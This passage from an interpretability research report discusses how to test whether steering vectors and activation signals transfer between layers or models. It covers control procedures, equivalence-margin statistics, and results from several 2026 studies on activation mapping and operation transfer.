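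In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) mapped activations between models with a small neural network. For three pairs of models, the correct activation was the closest match among 20 candidates in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. But inserting mapped activations during generation moved the text towards the source question in only one of the three pairs.

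### Controls for a fitted map

A fair test of a map between layers 10 and 20 could run as follows:

1. Fit the map on texts without the concept.
2. Test it on concepts that played no part in the fit, and leave close relatives of those concepts out as well.
3. Shuffle the pairs, refit, and repeat the test with this equally flexible map.
4. Compare the mapped vector with raw and scaled copies, and with the receiving layer's own direction.
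5. Repeat everything from layer 20 to layer 10, for probes as well as steering vectors.
6. Run the procedure on a case where transfer is known to work.

Sadeghi and Becker followed the first step, but their maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, with an R² of 0.13 to 0.47 compared with 0.48 to 0.70. When such a map fails to carry a concept, the map itself may be the problem. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* gives a good example of how to leave related concepts out of the fitting data. It never tested a map on a word if the map had been fitted on another word with the same stem, and for image classifiers it also left out categories close in meaning.

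*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares each steering vector with three controls of the same length: a random vector, a perpendicular one, and one from the wrong layer or source. It counts the steering vector's effect as specific only if every control produces less than half that effect.

Zhang and Xin's experiment shows why the last step matters. They put the larger model's own activations back in through the same procedure, and accuracy stayed at 8.8%, so the procedure did no harm. But they had no case in which help from the smaller model was known to work. When the smaller model wrote out its information as text, accuracy was 8.3%, no better than with no help. Replacing the activations did harm accuracy, but the lack of benefit may only mean that the smaller model had nothing useful to pass on.

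### "Without loss" and equivalence margins

To claim that a signal moves without loss, a researcher has to choose an equivalence margin in advance, the largest loss that would still count as none. Suppose the native vector succeeds on 80% of prompts and the moved one on 78%, using separate prompts for each. With success rates p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ prompts, an approximate 95% interval for the loss is

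(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

| Prompts at each site | 95% interval for the loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | −9.3 to 13.3 |
| 2,000 | −0.5 to 4.5 |

Both intervals include zero, so neither difference is significant. But the true loss could be as large as about 13 points with 100 prompts, and about 4.5 points with 2,000. If the margin is 5 points, only the larger study supports the claim. An observed loss of 2 points needs about 1,420 prompts per site to meet that margin. If the true loss is 2 points, a study of that size would meet the margin only about half the time.

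Using the same prompts at both sites is more efficient. If b is the number of prompts on which only the native vector succeeds and c the number on which only the moved one does, the interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

With 100 prompts, b = 5 and c = 3, the loss is again 2 points, but the interval is now roughly −3.5 to 7.5.

The margin should apply to the vector's effect, not to the success rate. If the model succeeds on 70% of prompts without steering, 80% with the native vector and 78% with the moved one, the 2-point loss looks small but is a fifth of the native vector's effect.

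Repeated runs on the same question don't count as independent prompts. Cárdenas Piepereit's one positive result is a success rate of 23.3%, with an interval of 10% to 40%, from 30 trials. These were ten questions run with three random seeds each, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds in advance. They counted a transferred direction as strongly shared if it kept at least 80% of the native effect, and as weak if it kept less than 50%. But they applied these thresholds to point estimates, and a stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie above 80%.

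### Value codes in "Portable Semantics, Private Dialects"

*Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (Marincat, 2026) comes close to this standard with a code whose meaning is known exactly. Each "society" is a relay of four cells that share one frozen copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and a small trained adapter. The cells apply a series of operations to a number from 0 to 16, and each passes on its result as a packet of two 896-number vectors. In six restricted societies, each cell receives only its own part of the instructions.

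Within each society, swapping packets that carried the same value preserved behaviour in 94–100% of cases. In an earlier study, Marincat also moved packets into a new set of instructions with different operations, vocabulary and phrasing. Packets from all six societies kept their values perfectly in the new context. The societies still performed at chance on the full new task because they couldn't do the unfamiliar operations.

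Marincat then moved packets between societies, in all 30 ordered pairs. Packets could be copied unchanged or passed through a rotation, an affine map or a small neural network. Marincat fitted the maps on nine of the 17 values and tested them on the other eight, with new operations and phrasing. A pair passed only if accuracy was at least 90% in every test condition and shuffled packets did far worse.

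Two societies with the same initial weights but different orders of training data could exchange raw packets perfectly in both directions. Another such pair was only partly compatible, with accuracy falling as low as 87.5% in one direction, just below the threshold, and 75% in the other. All 26 transfers between societies with different initial weights failed with every map.

| Map between societies with different initial weights | Average accuracy on values left out of the fit |
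|---|---|
| None | 4.1% |
| Rotation | 35.6% |
| Affine map | 19.9% |
| Small neural network | 10.3% |

The rotation reached 99.8% on average for the nine values used in the fit, even at relay positions where Marincat hadn't fitted it. Guessing would give 5.9%. Without testing the eight unseen values, these societies would have seemed to share a code up to a rotation. The more flexible maps did worse than the rotation on those unseen values.

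Every society read its own packets perfectly, so the way packets were inserted can't have caused the failures. As Marincat acknowledges, the failures don't prove that no suitable map exists. The nine values used for fitting span at most nine dimensions, apart from noise. If the other eight values lie partly outside that space, a map fitted on the nine couldn't place them correctly even if a perfect rotation existed.

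An exploratory comparison in the same paper shows why each transfer needs its own baseline. It paired a restricted society with a twin that had the same initial weights and tasks, but whose cells had access to all the instructions. At the last packet between cells, the restricted society followed the twin's packets in 65% of cases, while the twin followed the restricted society's in 27.5%. But the restricted society followed its own packets in every case, while the twin followed its own in only 42.5%. Dividing each transfer rate by the receiving society's rate on its own packets gives about 0.65 in both directions, so the apparent asymmetry was mostly a difference in how reliably each society follows any packet.

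### Moving an operation between numbers and letters

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses the same internal signal for an operation when it is applied to different symbols. The symbols were the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and four-digit binary strings. The operations were taking the next item, taking the previous one, and mirroring the sequence.

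In Shan's example, the model processes the number 3 twice, once with an instruction to give the previous item and once with an instruction to give the next. Shan subtracts the "next" activation from the "previous" one and adds the difference to a run in which the model is asked for the letter after i. If the difference carries the operation, the answer should change from j to h. If it carries the source answer, 2, the answer should change to the corresponding letter instead.

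Shan listed 36 such transfers before the main experiment and tested them in two rounds, keeping the second round's prompts set aside until she had finished the first. Many transfers were ineligible because the model couldn't do the underlying task reliably. Five passed the first round and three passed the second, but only one passed both. That transfer changed "next" to "previous" between integers and letters, with one style of prompt.

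For that transfer, recovery was 0.55 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.65), where 1 means that the preference for h over j changed as much as it would under the other instruction. Random vectors of the same length recovered very little, but a vector for the wrong operation recovered about 0.29. The part specific to the operation is therefore about 0.27, with 0.37 in one direction between the symbol sets and 0.16 in the other.

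Changing "previous" to "next" uses the same differences with the sign reversed, so a simple linear code should support both. That transfer passed the first round but narrowly failed the second, after correction for the number of tests. Shan also repeated the successful test with different software and got identical figures. This is a good check on the software but not an independent replication, because the model and data were the same. She had recorded the plan privately, not in a public registry.

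| Test | What moves | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Marincat, new instructions | A packet carrying a value | Context |
| Marincat, pairs of societies | A packet carrying a value | Model |
| Shan | The difference between two operations | Context |
| Bogdanov and Huang | Values of shared features | Context (language) |
| Zhang and Xin | Whole activations | Model |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Whole activations | Model and context |

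None of these tests moves a signal between two layers of the same model. They are useful here mainly for their controls, which a researcher could apply to layers 10 and 20 while keeping the prompt and model fixed.

### Whether a code that needs a map is shared

Suppose a single rotation, fitted on neutral text, moves the signals for hundreds of unseen concepts from layer 10 to layer 20 with their full effect, but copying the signals unchanged fails. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the two layers share a code.

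The argument that a concept signal can be moved is that the relations between concepts matter more than their coordinates. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* makes this precise for pairs of models, using the side effects of steering. For example, steering a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The paper proves, to a first approximation, that two models' steering vectors have the same pattern of side effects and the same relative lengths if and only if a rotation and a common change of scale connect them. Real models match less closely. At mid-depth, an unrestricted linear map predicted the side effects with a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for a rotation. Correcting only for how much each model's vectors vary along different axes raised the rotation's correlation to 0.84, so the corrected rotation seems to capture most of what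 any linear map could.

The case against counting a rotated code as shared is stronger for two layers of one model than for two models. Two models need some map because their coordinates are unrelated, but the layers of one model already share coordinates. This report requires a shared code to use the same direction at every site, so a code that needs a rotation does not qualify. Sadeghi and Becker are similarly careful about their maps, which test what a direction does in the receiving model, not whether the two representations are identical.

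One test is whether the network itself applies the map. If adding the layer-10 direction after layer 10 changes layer 20 in the mapped direction, the layers in between perform the translation, and the two codes are stages of one computation. If the change at layer 20 doesn't match the mapped direction, the map may only reflect that both layers respond to the same texts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's map captured the network's own translation, since they fitted it to the changes that injected vectors caused.

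If the codes of two layers differ by more than scale, "translatable" describes them more accurately than "shared". This doesn't apply to the internal vectors of two heads, whose coordinates are arbitrary, so a raw mismatch between them isn't evidence of different codes. A single rotation that works for hundreds of concepts that weren't used to fit it is a real discovery about the model, but fitting a separate rotation to each concept provides no evidence, because some rotation connects any two vectors of equal length.
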